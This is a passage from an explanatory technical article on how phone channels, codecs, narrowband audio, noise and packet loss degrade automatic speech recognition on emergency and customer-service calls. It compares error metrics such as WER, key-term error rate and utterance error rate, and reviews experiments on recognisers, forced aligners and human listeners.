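# Reliability of speech recognition on emergency and customer-service phone calls

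## How a phone call becomes a transcript, and how errors are counted

A speech recogniser is software that turns recorded or live speech into text, a task engineers call automatic speech recognition (ASR). Phone services have used recognisers for decades, at first for menus that could tell "billing" from "repairs". Customer-service lines now also run voice agents, which are programs that hold a whole conversation. A recogniser transcribes what the caller says, a language model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it. In *MU-BENCH*, a benchmark built from calls to an AI banking agent, Li and Ray (2026) mention disputed charges and prescription refills among the jobs companies give such agents. In an emergency centre, the text may go to a dispatcher, who questions the caller, decides what help to send, or does both. It may also go to a program that helps with triage, which means deciding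 how urgent a call is and what response it gets.

*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of how speech recognisers fail in voice agents, reports that today's recognisers routinely get fewer than five words in a hundred wrong on standard test recordings. Much of that test material is clean recordings of people reading aloud. A phone call differs from it at almost every stage from speech to transcript.

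### From the kitchen to the screen

A woman calls an emergency number from her kitchen because her husband has collapsed. She says, "He is not breathing." The television is on, and her son is talking to his father.

The microphone picks up all this mixed together. If she has put the phone on the floor to free her hands, her voice also reaches the microphone more weakly and with more echo from the walls. The handset then usually applies noise suppression, software that estimates which part of the sound is speech and turns down the rest. This works tolerably against a fan but badly against a television presenter, whose voice is also speech. Zolkepli (2026), in *The Voice on the Line*, describes the two ways this filtering causes recognition errors. Either other people's words leak into the transcript, or the filter removes some of the caller's own.

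Next the phone measures the sound wave thousands of times a second (sampling), and a codec compresses the measurements for transmission and rebuilds the sound at the other end. On a data network, the compressed speech travels in packets, each holding a few hundredths of a second. Some packets arrive too late to use or not at all. The receiving equipment fills each gap by stretching or repeating the sound before it, which is usually good enough for a human listener but may blur or lose a short consonant.

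The centre's recording system stores the call, sometimes with caller and dispatcher on separate channels and sometimes mixed into one. Recording can leave artefacts in the audio. In one set of call-centre recordings, Zolkepli found that 51% of 10-millisecond slices were digital silence, a run of exact zeros that no real room produces.

Voice activity detection then identifies the stretches of audio that contain speech and passes them to the recogniser. If it cuts off too early, for example when a frightened caller stops for breath, the recogniser gets only part of the sentence. A batch system transcribes after the recording is complete, so it can use the end of a sentence to interpret its beginning. A streaming system transcribes while the person speaks, so it has to choose words with less context.

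In the last step, a person or an automated agent acts on the text. A dispatcher who reads a live transcript has usually heard the caller as well and can ask again. The agent in Li and Ray's calls has only the transcript when it checks a caller's identity or raises a credit limit, so it can catch a wrong word only by asking a follow-up question.

### What 8,000 samples a second leave out

Traditional phone systems sample audio 8,000 times a second. Recording a tone takes at least two samples per cycle, to catch both its rise and its fall, so the highest frequency the audio can carry is 4,000 cycles a second, or 4 kHz.

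Higher tones do not simply vanish if they reach the sampler. They turn into lower ones. At 8,000 samples a second, the *n*th sample of a 5 kHz tone is

$$\cos\left(2\pi\cdot\frac{5000\,n}{8000}\right)=\cos\left(2\pi n-2\pi\cdot\frac{3000\,n}{8000}\right)=\cos\left(2\pi\cdot\frac{3000\,n}{8000}\right)$$

which is also the *n*th sample of a 3 kHz tone. Nothing later in the chain could tell the two apart. Phones therefore filter out the high frequencies before sampling, and since no real filter cuts off perfectly sharply, they start below the limit. *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026), a benchmark of Amharic speech under phone conditions, gives the typical band as 300 to 3,400 Hz.

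Vowels survive a narrowband phone call better than fricatives, the hissing consonants that a speaker makes by forcing air through a narrow gap. *The perceptual significance of high-frequency energy in the human voice* (Monson, Hunter and colleagues, 2014) reviews measurements from 20 talkers in which the energy of "f" peaked at about 8 kHz, "s" at about 7 kHz and "sh" near 4 kHz. Women's "s" and "z" were higher than men's, at 7.5 kHz compared with 6.2 kHz. Other measurements in the review put the peak of "s" anywhere from 3 to 8 kHz, so the loss varies between speakers. Still, a narrowband call removes the strongest part of most people's "s" and "f", leaving a faint hiss and the way the neighbouring vowel starts or stops. The spoken names of the letters S and F differ mainly in these consonants, which is why people spelling a surname over the phone say "S for sugar".

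Engineers knew about the loss and accepted it. Monson and colleagues recount that in the listening tests behind the telephone band, people still identified about 95% of speech items correctly with everything above 4 kHz removed. That is enough for conversation, where listeners can fill in the rest from context. Context helps less with unfamiliar words, such as a street name the listener has never heard. In another experiment from their review, children learning made-up words needed three times as many repetitions when the sound stopped at 4 kHz as when it stopped at 9 kHz.

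### What the codec does to the rest

The standard codec of the phone network is G.711, which the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, first adopted in 1972. The text in ITU's *Pulse Code Modulation (PCM) of Voice Frequencies* (1988) is still in force and prescribes 8,000 samples a second with eight binary digits each:

$$8\ \text{bits}\times 8{,}000\ \text{samples per second}=64{,}000\ \text{bits per second}=64\ \text{kbit/s}$$

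Eight bits allow only 256 different values, so G.711 spaces them unevenly. In the European version, the steps are 2 units wide near silence and 128 units wide at the loud end of a scale that runs to 4,096. Rounding errors are therefore larger in louder sounds, and for all but the quietest sounds a step is about 3 to 6% of the value it represents. This rounding distorts the sound only mildly, and most of the accuracy a recogniser loses to G.711 is due to the narrow frequency band.

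Mobile networks lacked the capacity to carry 64 kbit/s per call, so their codecs compress speech using a fairly simple model of the voice. In this model, a source (the buzz of the vocal folds or the hiss of moving air) feeds a tube whose shape the tongue and lips keep changing. About every 20 milliseconds, the encoder computes a filter that approximates the tube's current shape. It uses linear prediction, which finds the weights that best predict each sample from the handful before it. The encoder transmits those weights and a rough description of the source, and the decoder uses both to build a new sound wave that resembles the original.

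*Automatic Recognition of Wideband Telephone Speech*, by Bauer, Abel and colleagues, simulates phone speech using AMR, a common mobile codec, at 12.2 kbit/s. At that rate, AMR uses 244 bits for 20 milliseconds of speech, compared with 1,280 for G.711. The AMR decoder produces a plausible voice rather than a copy of the original, and its model fits one person speaking better than two people talking at once or a voice over a siren. Tay and colleagues found that the number of extra errors this causes varies a good deal with the codec and the language.

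### Narrowband and wideband calls

Narrowband phone audio has 8,000 samples a second and carries nothing above 4 kHz. Wideband audio, which phone companies sell as "HD voice", has 16,000 samples a second and carries frequencies up to about 7 or 8 kHz, enough to keep most of the sound of an "s".

| Codec | Samples per second | Where it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| G.711 | 8,000 | Landlines, internet telephony, fallback between networks |
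| AMR | 8,000 | Older mobile phones and networks |
| AMR-WB | 16,000 | "HD voice" mobile calls, including calls over 4G |
| G.722 | 16,000 | Newer cordless phones, fixed internet telephony |
| Opus | 8,000 to 48,000 | Calls from web browsers |
| EVS | 8,000 to 48,000 | Newer mobile phones |

*Additional WebRTC Audio Codecs for Interoperability* (Proust, 2016), a guide to connecting browser calls with the phone network, describes most of these uses, and Oracle's *EVS Codec Transcoding Support* gives the rates for EVS. A modern phone therefore nominally supports at least wideband audio. The mobile-industry specification reproduced in iTecSpec's *Media codecs* requires ordinary handsets to support an even wider band.

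A call carries wideband audio only if every link supports it. The two ends negotiate a codec when the call starts, and if they share nothing better, they fall back on G.711 and the wideband quality is lost, Proust writes. If they share no codec at all, a gateway between the networks has to decode the speech and re-encode it in another format. Proust puts the typical damage from re-encoding at 0.2 to 0.3 points of mean opinion score, the average rating that test listeners give on a five-point scale, even when the call stays wideband throughout. Lost packets make it worse, since each leg of the call fills in its own gaps and the effects accumulate. A recording system that stores 8,000 samples a second narrows the call as much as an old exchange does.

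Customer-service calls are still normally narrowband. Li and Ray's callers used their own phones, but the audio was 8 kHz by the time anyone transcribed it. *Responsible ASR* (2026), on English and Hindi support calls, treats 8 kHz as a consequence of using the phone. Some developers choose a recogniser suited to that rate. For example, the agent in *Telephony Voice Agent for Banking Services* (2026) uses a model that Google optimised for 8 kHz audio. Others convert the call to 16 kHz because their recogniser is designed for that rate, but the conversion adds no information, and the upper half of the spectrum stays empty.

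Emergency calls in the United States are moving to next-generation 911 standards. Under these standards, calls reach the centre over internet protocols, and equipment on both sides has to negotiate audio and video formats, according to *Advancing Native MMES* (2026), a presentation by the 911 supplier INdigital. *EVRC-WB (Enhanced Variable Rate Codec-Wideband)*, a glossary entry from NENA, the US association for emergency numbers, links a wideband codec to the main such standard. So a centre can receive wideband calls. Whether a particular call arrives that way depends on the caller's phone and on every network and recorder after it, and the only way to find out is to check the recordings.

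### How the recogniser settles on words

A recogniser has two kinds of evidence. One is the sound. The other is what it has absorbed about language, namely which words tend to follow which. Older systems kept the two in separate parts and combined them by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{words}\mid\text{audio})\ \propto\ P(\text{audio}\mid\text{words})\times P(\text{words})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the sound fits a candidate sentence, and the second measures how likely the sentence is before the audio is considered. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) explain in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* that current systems merge these parts into a single network, which learns from huge amounts of speech paired with transcripts. In many designs, the network turns the audio into numerical summaries and then writes the text piece by piece, with each piece depending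 on the audio and the text already written. The language part of such a network can no longer be singled out, but the transcript still depends on a trade-off between how well the words fit the sound and how likely they are.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the recogniser rates "he is now breathing" five times as likely as "he is not breathing" from language alone. On a clear line, the sound fits "not" 50 times better than "now". Multiplying the two gives odds of 50 × 1/5, or 10 to 1 for "not", so the transcript is right. If the phone channel and the television blur the end of the word until the sound fits "not" only twice as well, the odds become 2 × 1/5, which is 2.5 to 1 in favour of "now". The sound still favours the right word, but too weakly to outweigh the expectation about language, which hasn't changed.

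This reliance on language usually helps, and recognisers would be useless on the phone without it. It helps least where speech is hardest to predict, such as in names, codes, house numbers and the small words that reverse a sentence's meaning. Harrington and colleagues corrected machine transcripts of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, recorded in a quiet room with a microphone at the neck. Even in these conditions, the recogniser, a variant of OpenAI's Whisper, transcribed "Bradford" correctly only 12 times out of 16, and its errors included "Brazil" and "profile". It also tidied grammar, changing "for long time" to "for a long time".

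More worryingly, the recogniser supplied words for 57 of the 69 stretches that the three researchers could not make out themselves. Some of those words may be right, but there is no way to check. In the transcript, words based mainly on the sound look the same as words based mainly on the recogniser's predictions.

Cutting the audio short has a similar effect. Tay and colleagues point out that recognisers learn mostly from complete sentences, so when a word or sentence breaks off, the model may add a likely ending that nobody spoke. Their example is the difference between "delete" and "delete all", which matters when a program is about to carry out the command. Fluent text that corresponds to nothing said is called hallucination.

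### Word error rate

The usual measure of a transcript is word error rate (WER). A human first writes down what the speaker really said. Software then lines up this reference with the machine's transcript and finds the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), *D* the number of deletions (words missing from the transcript), *I* the number of insertions (extra words) and *N* the number of words spoken. The rate can pass 100% because insertions add errors without increasing *N*. If a caller says "yes" and the transcript reads "yes thank you very much", the WER is 400%.

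WER is easy to compute and compare, and for a long dictated text it is a fair guide to how much typing the corrections will take. But it gives every word the same weight. If the woman calling from the kitchen says "he is not breathing" and the transcript reads "he is now breathing", one substitution in four words gives a WER of 25%, and the meaning is reversed. If she stammers "Um he is is not breathing" and the transcript reads "he is not breathing", two deletions in six words give a higher WER of 33%, although the dispatcher loses no information.

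Averaging over whole calls makes this worse. In a 300-word call, one wrong digit in a house number adds only a third of a percentage point to the error rate.

Spelling conventions also affect WER. One caller in Li and Ray's collection gives an email address as "Ashley dot Brown at email dot com", and a recogniser writes ashley.brown@email.com. A word-for-word comparison counts one substitution and six deletions in seven words, a WER of 100%, even though the transcript is perfect. Researchers therefore normalise both texts before comparing them, for instance by removing punctuation and writing all numbers the same way. Two WER figures are comparable only if the normalisation was the same, and it sometimes affects WER more than the choice of recogniser does.

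### Key terms and whole turns

One remedy is to count only the words that matter for a decision, such as symptoms, drugs, names and addresses. The key-term error rate is the number of those terms that the transcript gets wrong or leaves out, divided by the number that the caller spoke. It measures something more useful than WER does, but researchers have to decide which terms belong on the list. A list of medical nouns would include "breathing" but leave out "not", so a transcript that changed "he is not breathing" to "he is now breathing" would be scored as having no errors. The rate also misses symptoms that the recogniser adds, unless researchers count added terms separately.

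Li and Ray instead count errors by whole caller turn. Their utterance error rate (UER) is the share of turns whose transcript seriously distorts the meaning or misspells any part of a value that the agent asked for, such as a name or a confirmation code. They average UER over the five languages in their test. A language model judges the turns, after they checked its judgments against those of human raters.

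The three measures give different results even on a few sentences. In this example, the key terms are "not", "breathing" and the three words of the address.

| Caller says | Transcript | WER | Key-term error rate | Error under UER? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is not breathing | he is now breathing | 1/4 = 25% | 1/2 = 50% | Yes |
| Um he is is not breathing | he is not breathing | 2/6 = 33% | 0/2 = 0% | No |
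| We are at forty Mill Street | we are at fourteen Mill Street | 1/6 = 17% | 1/3 = 33% | Yes |
| All three turns | | 4/16 = 25% | 2/7 = 29% | 2/3 = 67% |

The turn with the highest WER is the only harmless one. Li and Ray found the same divergence in real phone audio. Across six commercial recognisers, turns in which callers supplied a requested value had a lower WER than the other turns (15.0% against 18.7%) but a much higher UER (28.6% against 17.0%). They note that part of the UER gap follows from how UER is defined, since one wrong letter in a name is enough to fail the turn. That definition seems right for a bank that looks up customers by name.

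UER counts a long turn with four serious mistakes the same as a short turn with one, so the result depends on where annotators divide the call into turns. UER also does not measure how harmful a mistake is, so a misspelled email address and a patient wrongly transcribed as "now breathing" each count as one failed turn.

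## Experiments that pass clean speech through a phone channel

To find out how much a phone line harms speech recognition, engineers take recordings from a quiet room, send a copy through the line and transcribe both versions. The speaker, the words and the room are the same each time, so the line accounts for any difference in the error rate:

$$\text{extra WER}=\text{WER}_{\text{after the line}}-\text{WER}_{\text{before the line}}$$

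Researchers who simulate the phone line on a computer can also add one fault at a time, starting with the narrow band alone, then a codec, then lost packets. They can't do this with recordings of real calls, because the faults are already combined. A call from a kitchen with the television on reaches the centre with the effects of the narrow band, the codec and the television mixed together, and there is no clean version to compare it with.

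The speakers in these experiments are not making phone calls, and most are reading aloud. Real callers also react to a bad line by raising their voices, slowing down or repeating the address, whereas recorded speech does not change in response to the channel. The experiments therefore measure how a channel affects a given piece of speech, but they are a poor guide to the error rate an emergency centre should expect.

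The harm also depends on the audio used to train the recogniser. Narrowband calls lack part of the sound, which is a problem even for a system trained on narrowband audio. If a system was trained only on wideband audio, the remaining sound also differs from its training data. Two tests of the same codec can therefore give different results, and both be right, if their recognisers were trained on different audio.

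### Early tests, on older recognisers

TIMIT is a set of 6,300 sentences read aloud by 630 Americans, with the start and end of every speech sound marked by hand. Around 1990, engineers at the American phone company NYNEX played all of it into a handset and recorded the output at the far end of real phone lines. The result, N-TIMIT, let researchers test a recogniser on the same sentences with and without the phone network.

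Bauer and colleagues cite two studies that compared recognition of individual speech sounds on the clean TIMIT recordings and on N-TIMIT, the same recordings passed through a phone channel. The error rate was 24% higher on N-TIMIT in one study and 33% higher in the other. These increases are relative, so an error rate of 25% would become 31% or 33%. The effect on whole words may well be smaller, because words give a system more context from which to recover a lost "s".

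Researchers cannot tell from N-TIMIT which part of the phone network caused the extra errors, but mobile versions of TIMIT provide some evidence. In earlier work by Bauer's group, errors rose by 23% on a narrowband mobile version and by 19% on a version sent over a wideband mobile network. Doubling the bandwidth recovered only a small part of the loss, which suggests that the codec and the rest of the connection caused most of it.

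Möller and Bourlard (2001), in *Analytic Assessment of Telephone Transmission Impact on ASR Performance*, replaced the real line with a simulator that had a separate control for each fault. They tried 40 settings on two prototype recognisers for a restaurant information service:

| | Swiss-French recogniser | German recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Transcribe whole requests | Pick out 395 keywords |
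| Learned from | 4,293 calls over the Swiss phone network | Quiet office recordings limited to 4 kHz |
| Test speech | 150 requests, read by ten people | The 395 keywords, read by ten people |
| Words right before the phone channel | 57.4% (69.5% of keywords) | 68.1% |

The ordinary phone channel, with a band of 300 to 3,400 Hz and G.711 coding, lowered the Swiss-French score by about 10% and the German score by noticeably less. Möller and Bourlard attribute this to the sharp cut-off of their simulated band. The Swiss-French recogniser had been trained on speech from real phone lines, whose band limits probably varied, so the channel could be unfamiliar even to a system trained on calls.

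They also compared the recognisers' accuracy with ratings from the E-model, a formula that phone companies use to predict how people will rate a line. The best possible call gets 4.5 points, an ordinary G.711 call gets 4.41, and a call through G.726 gets 4.23. G.726 halves the data rate of G.711 by sending only the difference between each sample and a prediction of it. The predicted ratings for the two codecs are nearly equal, and the German recogniser handled G.726 well, but the Swiss-French one lost a lot of accuracy on it, and more when the speech went through G.726 twice. For the other codecs, including G.729 (common in internet telephony) and IS-54 (an early American mobile codec), accuracy mostly followed the order that the formula predicted, but fell less than the predicted ratings would suggest.

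Electrical noise on the line, by contrast, had little effect on either recogniser's accuracy until it reached about 31 to 36 dB below the speech, which is still less than a thousandth of the speech power. Above that level, accuracy fell much faster than the predicted human rating. A phone company that planned its network for human listeners could therefore build lines that sounded fine to them but were too noisy for a recogniser.

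When Möller and Bourlard combined line noise with the IS-54 codec, the damage from the two faults did not add up as the E-model assumes. The codec affected accuracy when the noise was low, but under strong noise the accuracy curves with and without the codec crossed. At one noise level the German recogniser did surprisingly well with the codec, which they could not explain. The test used ten speakers, so some of this may be chance. Even so, researchers cannot work out the error rate of a real call by adding the harm from a codec in one test to the harm from noise in another.

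Bauer and colleagues isolated the effect of bandwidth more carefully in 2014. They made two versions of about 70 hours of spontaneous German speech, a narrowband one encoded with AMR at 12.2 kbit/s and a wideband one encoded with AMR-WB at 12.65 kbit/s. They trained a separate recogniser on each version, so each was tested on the same kind of audio it was trained on. On seven hours of test speech, the WER was 39.58% for the narrowband system and 36.83% for the wideband system, a relative reduction of about 7%.

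That gain is modest compared with the one in an older dictation experiment cited in the paper, where doubling the sampling rate from 8 to 16 kHz cut errors by 20%. It also depended on having enough wideband training data. When the wideband recogniser was trained on only a quarter of the recordings, its WER rose to 42.83%, worse than that of the narrowband system trained on the full set. Such a shortage was usual in 2014, when companies had years of narrowband calls on file and hardly any wideband ones.

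All these recognisers were older designs that handle sound and language in separate parts. Most relied on hidden Markov models, which treat a word as a chain of short sound states and estimate how well each slice of audio fits each state. Even under good conditions, the recognisers made errors on a third or more of the words. Their error rates are no guide to how current systems perform, but current systems may share their uneven response to codecs, where the same codec can severely degrade one recogniser and barely affect another.

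### Current recognisers and their word errors

Few recent experiments give the WER of current recognisers under one codec at a time. Basu, K J and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting ASR performance*, ran one on Hindi. They tested a version of Whisper fine-tuned on Hindi and a recogniser with a different design, called a Conformer, on two public sets of recordings. Each recording went through four kinds of simulated phone transmission:

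| Condition | What they did to the audio | Effect on WER |
|---|---|---|
| "GSM (2G)" | Reduced it to 8,000 samples a second and passed it through the GSM codec | Consistently higher |
| "Narrowband (3G)" | Removed everything above 3.4 kHz, with no codec | Close to the original |
| "Wideband (4G)" | Removed everything above 8 kHz, with no codec | Close to the original |
| "Opus (5G)" | Passed it through the Opus codec | Slightly higher |

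In the experiment by Basu and colleagues, the narrowband condition removed the same high frequencies that GSM loses, but WER barely changed. The GSM codec itself, which dates from 1991 and compresses speech to 13 kbit/s, is therefore a more likely cause of the errors than limited bandwidth. Basu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that limited bandwidth is the most damaging of the audio factors, and they advise phone services to move to wideband codecs. That may still be good advice, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

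The network labels also overstate what was tested, because the test doesn't include AMR or AMR-WB, the usual codecs for such calls. The wideband condition barely changes the audio, since the original recordings contained nothing above 8 kHz. The good results labelled 3G and 4G therefore show that these two recognisers tolerate a filter, but not how they handle a mobile call.

Basu and colleagues also tested storing each sample with fewer bits. The recognisers stayed stable at 12 and 10 bits and got sharply worse at 8. This result does not apply to G.711, the 8-bit encoding used on landlines, because the test spaced the possible sample values evenly, while G.711 spaces them more closely for quiet sounds.

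The experiment also leaves out G.729, EVS, a second round of encoding and packet loss, any of which a real call may involve. Tay and colleagues found that codec damage varies with the language, which is another reason not to apply the Hindi results to English or Spanish calls.

### Word timing under six phone conditions

*Where Words Begin and End* (Zolkepli, October 2026) covers more codecs but measures word timing, not word errors. It tests forced aligners, programs that receive a recording with its correct transcript and mark when each word starts and stops. Because an aligner is given the words, the results don't show whether a recogniser would have got them right. Call centres use such timings for subtitles and to train software that detects when a caller has finished speaking.

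Zolkepli took 1,344 sentences from TIMIT, containing 11,025 words with hand-marked boundaries. He removed everything outside 300 to 3,400 Hz, reduced the audio to 8,000 samples a second and passed it through a real implementation of each codec. He then measured how far each codec had delayed the sound and shifted it back, so that codec delay would not be counted as aligner error. Most codecs added negligible delay, but MP3 at this sampling rate shifted every sentence by 138 milliseconds. Companies often archive calls as low-rate MP3, so word times taken from such an archive may all be off by that amount.

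The table gives the average distance from the human marks in milliseconds. The row "8 kHz" is the narrow band without any codec.

| Condition | Montreal Forced Aligner, first English model | Montreal Forced Aligner, second English model | Qwen3-ForcedAligner | MMS, best of four versions | Whisper, through the program stable-ts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19.1 | 21.3 | 30.1 | 29.2 | 77.5 |
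| 8 kHz | 25.3 | 28.1 | 52.7 | 29.8 | 78.8 |
| G.711 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 50.1 | 29.8 | 78.3 |
| G.726 | 26.8 | 37.2 | 54.4 | 29.8 | 78.1 |
| GSM | 25.8 | 29.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 | 77.8 |
| Opus | 25.5 | 29.2 | 52.3 | 30.2 | 78.7 |
| MP3 | 25.4 | 27.3 | 64.8 | 30.4 | 78.2 |

For the aligners that became less accurate, the narrow band caused most of the added error. The error of Qwen3-ForcedAligner, which uses a speech language model, rose from 30.1 to 52.7 ms before any codec was applied, and the share of word boundaries it placed within 50 ms of the human mark fell from 84.6% to 64.0%. By comparison, four trained people who marked another set of recordings differed from each other by 26 ms on average. The codecs added little further error, except MP3 for Qwen3-ForcedAligner and G.726 for one model of the Montreal Forced Aligner.

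Zolkepli's G.726 result resembles the one Möller and Bourlard reported 25 years earlier. In both studies, the codec made one of two systems less accurate but not the other. Zolkepli's two systems are the same program with different models of English. A claim that a recogniser "works with G.726" therefore applies only to that version of that product.

The MMS aligners hardly changed in any condition. They use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which assigns each letter to one or two brief instants and marks the time between as blank. A CTC model tends to place the first letter of a word about 33 ms late on clean speech, and Zolkepli measured the same delay after G.711, so the phone channel doesn't cause much of its error. This only partly explains the stable results, because the best MMS version was about as accurate as Qwen3-ForcedAligner on clean speech and far better on narrowband.

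In the Hindi experiment, Basu and colleagues found that the narrow band did little harm and GSM did much more. For Zolkepli's sensitive aligners, the narrow band did more harm than GSM. Recognition and alignment depend on different information in the sound. A recogniser can often work out a word that starts with a faint "s" from the words around it. An aligner is given the word and has to find the moment the "s" begins, and most of the energy that marks this moment lies above 4 kHz. Unfamiliar audio may also play a part, because the Montreal Forced Aligner was trained on clean wideband speech, and Zolkepli's own aligner, trained partly on phone-like audio, lost very little accuracy. Whatever the reason, timing results don't show how many words a recogniser will get wrong.

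Zolkepli also checked the simulation against real phone lines. He ran the aligners on Buckeye, a set of recorded interviews, before and after simulated G.711, and then on Switchboard, a set of conversations over real landlines. The first model of the Montreal Forced Aligner missed by 21.0 ms on the clean interviews, 26.6 ms after simulated G.711 and 36.5 ms on the landline calls. Qwen3-ForcedAligner missed by 30.9, 42.2 and 42.3 ms. The simulation therefore came close to the landline result for Qwen3-ForcedAligner but understated the error for the Montreal model. The speakers and conversations also differ between the two sets, so the phone lines may not be the cause of that gap.

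### How well people understand speech through the same codecs

Human listeners provide a useful comparison, since a recogniser that fails on speech nobody could understand has a better excuse than one that fails on speech everyone understands. US government engineers have tested people on AMR because police and fire services were considering it for their radios. The engineers used a rhyme test. The listener hears "Please select the word bed" and chooses among "led", "fed", "bed", "red", "wed" and "shed". Somebody who hears nothing at all still gets one word in six right by guessing, so the scoring removes this share:

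$$\text{intelligibility}=\frac{6}{5}\left(p-\frac{1}{6}\right)$$

Here *p* is the share of correct choices. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1.

Atkinson, Voran and Catellier (2012), in *Intelligibility of the Adaptive Multi-Rate Speech Coder in Emergency-Response Environments*, tested intelligibility with 15 people from fire, police and other public-safety services. They played recorded speech from the mouth of a dummy, surrounded it with noise and sent the sound through AMR, traditional analogue radio or the digital radio standard Project 25. Some conditions added a firefighter's breathing mask. Typical intelligibility was about 0.77 with no noise and no mask, and about 0.17 with a mask and a chainsaw cutting through a roof. The listeners also sat in steady noise, to imitate work at a fire, which probably explains why even the easiest condition scored so far below 1.

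How AMR compared with analogue radio depended on the background noise. At 12.2 kbit/s, it was less intelligible than analogue in quiet, and also against a rock band and a talking crowd. It was more intelligible with the chainsaw. With a firefighter's alarm sounding, it was more intelligible for the ten listeners with normal hearing, but equal to analogue across all fifteen listeners. It was never less intelligible than Project 25. AMR compared best with analogue in the alarm and chainsaw noise, even though its model of the voice doesn't represent such sounds, so the theory behind a codec doesn't reliably predict how well people will understand speech through it.

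AMR speech was less intelligible at 7.4 kbit/s than at 12.2 kbit/s in quiet, with the alarm and with the chainsaw. Mobile networks can switch to the lower rate when the radio signal is weak and use the saved capacity to protect against transmission errors. Test results for AMR are therefore hard to interpret if the report doesn't give the data rate.

*Crowdsourced Multilingual Speech Intelligibility Testing* (2024) compares narrowband with wideband audio, which none of these conditions does, in English, German, Spanish, French and Mandarin. In quiet, listeners in all five languages confused more consonants after narrowband G.711 than in wideband audio. Mandarin listeners did not have significantly more trouble with tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish otherwise identical syllables. This makes sense because a narrowband call removes the hiss in some consonants but keeps enough of the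 voice for listeners to follow its pitch. The amount of useful information it removes therefore differs between languages.

The rhyme test is harder than a conversation because the carrier sentence gives no hint about the word, so the listener has to rely on the consonant. It is also easier because the answer is always one of six words shown on a screen. An intelligibility of 0.94 is therefore not equivalent to a WER of 6%, and people and machines can only be compared properly on the same task.

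### Lost packets

A codec distorts speech in much the same way throughout a call. Every sound still arrives in some form, and a recogniser can learn what speech through that codec is like. Packet loss removes pieces of the call at unpredictable moments, and the receiving equipment fills the gaps with sound it generates itself.

Spoken quickly, the "not" in "He is not breathing" lasts perhaps a fifth of a second, or ten packets of 20 ms. If all ten are lost and the receiver stretches the end of "is" to fill the gap, the result sounds like "he is breathing" with a slight drawl. The recogniser then has no evidence for "not", whereas the blurred word in the earlier example still left it some, and "he is breathing" is a likely sentence. Filling the gap also removes the silence that might have warned a listener that something was missing.

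Losses on mobile networks tend to come in bursts, and this matters more than the overall rate suggests. Voran and Catellier (2017), in *Intelligibility Robustness of Five Speech Codec Modes in Frame-Erasure and Background-Noise Environments*, simulated bursts with two probabilities. One, *q*, is the chance of losing a piece of the call when the previous piece was lost. The other, *p*, is the chance of losing a piece when the previous one arrived. For a share *r* of lost pieces and an average gap of *L* pieces,

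$$q=1-\frac{1}{L},\qquad p=\frac{r\,(1-q)}{1-r}$$

They worked in pieces of 40 ms, each containing two codec frames. A loss rate of 10% with an average gap of 100 ms means *r* = 0.1 and *L* = 2.5, which gives *q* = 0.6 and *p* ≈ 0.044. A piece therefore has a 60% chance of being lost if the previous one was lost, and about a 4.4% chance otherwise. If the losses were independent, both probabilities would be 0.1 and most gaps would last only 40 ms.

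Voran and Catellier then gave listeners the same rhyme test, 2,160 times for each condition, with mild coffee-shop noise behind the voice. All the codecs were wideband and ran at about 13 kbit/s. The last column shows a mode of EVS that sends backup data for some frames, which the decoder can use to rebuild them.

| Frames lost | Average gap | AMR-WB | EVS | EVS with backup data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
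| 0% | none | 0.938 | 0.941 | 0.939 |
| 5% | 80 ms | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.932 |
| 10% | 100 ms | 0.889 | 0.901 | 0.918 |
| 20% | 140 ms | 0.805 | 0.817 | 0.848 |
| 30% | 180 ms | 0.709 | 0.695 | 0.751 |

People did well with 5% loss. At 10%, they did about as badly as with no loss but noise 10 dB below the voice. The average gap also grows with the loss rate in these conditions, so the effect of losing more speech can't be separated from the effect of losing longer stretches using this table.

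The backup data helped modestly, letting a call lose about three more frames in every hundred at the same intelligibility. In a second experiment, Voran and Catellier deleted one to eleven consecutive frames from the word the listener had to identify. The backup mode had a clear advantage only for some gaps of three to nine frames (60 to 180 ms). Shorter gaps did too little harm for it to matter, and longer ones left too little of the word to repair.

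A listener who misses a word knows that a word was there, but a recogniser's transcript may show no trace of the gap, depending partly on how the receiver fills it. *Q-BWE* (2026), a study of software that restores missing high frequencies, compared leaving gaps silent with repeating the last frame that had arrived, at losses of 3% and 5%. Repetition scored better on measures of how good speech sounds to people, while silence sometimes kept the sound wave closer to the original. These two aims can therefore conflict, and phone equipment favours how speech sounds to people. The losses were independent, so most gaps lasted only 20 ms. *Q-BWE* measured sound quality but not word recognition, so it doesn't show which method is better for a recogniser.

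In research on police and fire radio, Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025) directly compared people and speech recognisers on damaged recordings. For *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*, they used a synthetic voice to read 60 random New Jersey licence plates in the radio alphabet, where "alfa" stands for A and "bravo" for B. They encoded each recording with AMR-WB or a Project 25 codec and corrupted the data in bursts of up to ten bits. When bits are corrupted, the decoder still receives data and may turn it into the wrong sound, whereas a lost packet gives it nothing to decode. Both kinds of damage are brief and come without warning.

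Twenty-nine people recruited online heard each recording once and typed the plate. A program did the same job with Whisper or Google's speech recogniser. It then matched each transcribed word to the most similar word of the radio alphabet, so a transcript that said "brava" would still count as B. Janak and colleagues scored each answer by the number of characters someone would have to change, add or remove to correct it:

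$$\text{score}=1-\frac{\text{corrections needed}}{\text{length of the longer plate}}$$

One wrong letter in a six-character plate gives 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

People outperformed every version of the program, by the widest margin when errors came in long bursts. As bursts got longer, people did steadily worse with the Project 25 codec but not with AMR-WB. The gap between people and the program is hard to attribute to context, because a random plate provides none and the program had the radio alphabet to work with, just as the listeners did. People seem to have extracted more information from the damaged sound.

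That lead may since have grown or shrunk. Janak and colleagues used Google's general recogniser from the models available in October 2023, although Google also offered one for phone calls. They ran the medium and large versions of Whisper without adapting either to radio speech.

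## Experiments with background noise, microphones and silence

Noise gets into a call before any codec does, because the television and the caller's voice are already mixed when they reach the microphone. Engineers describe such a mixture by its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech relative to the power of the noise, in decibels:

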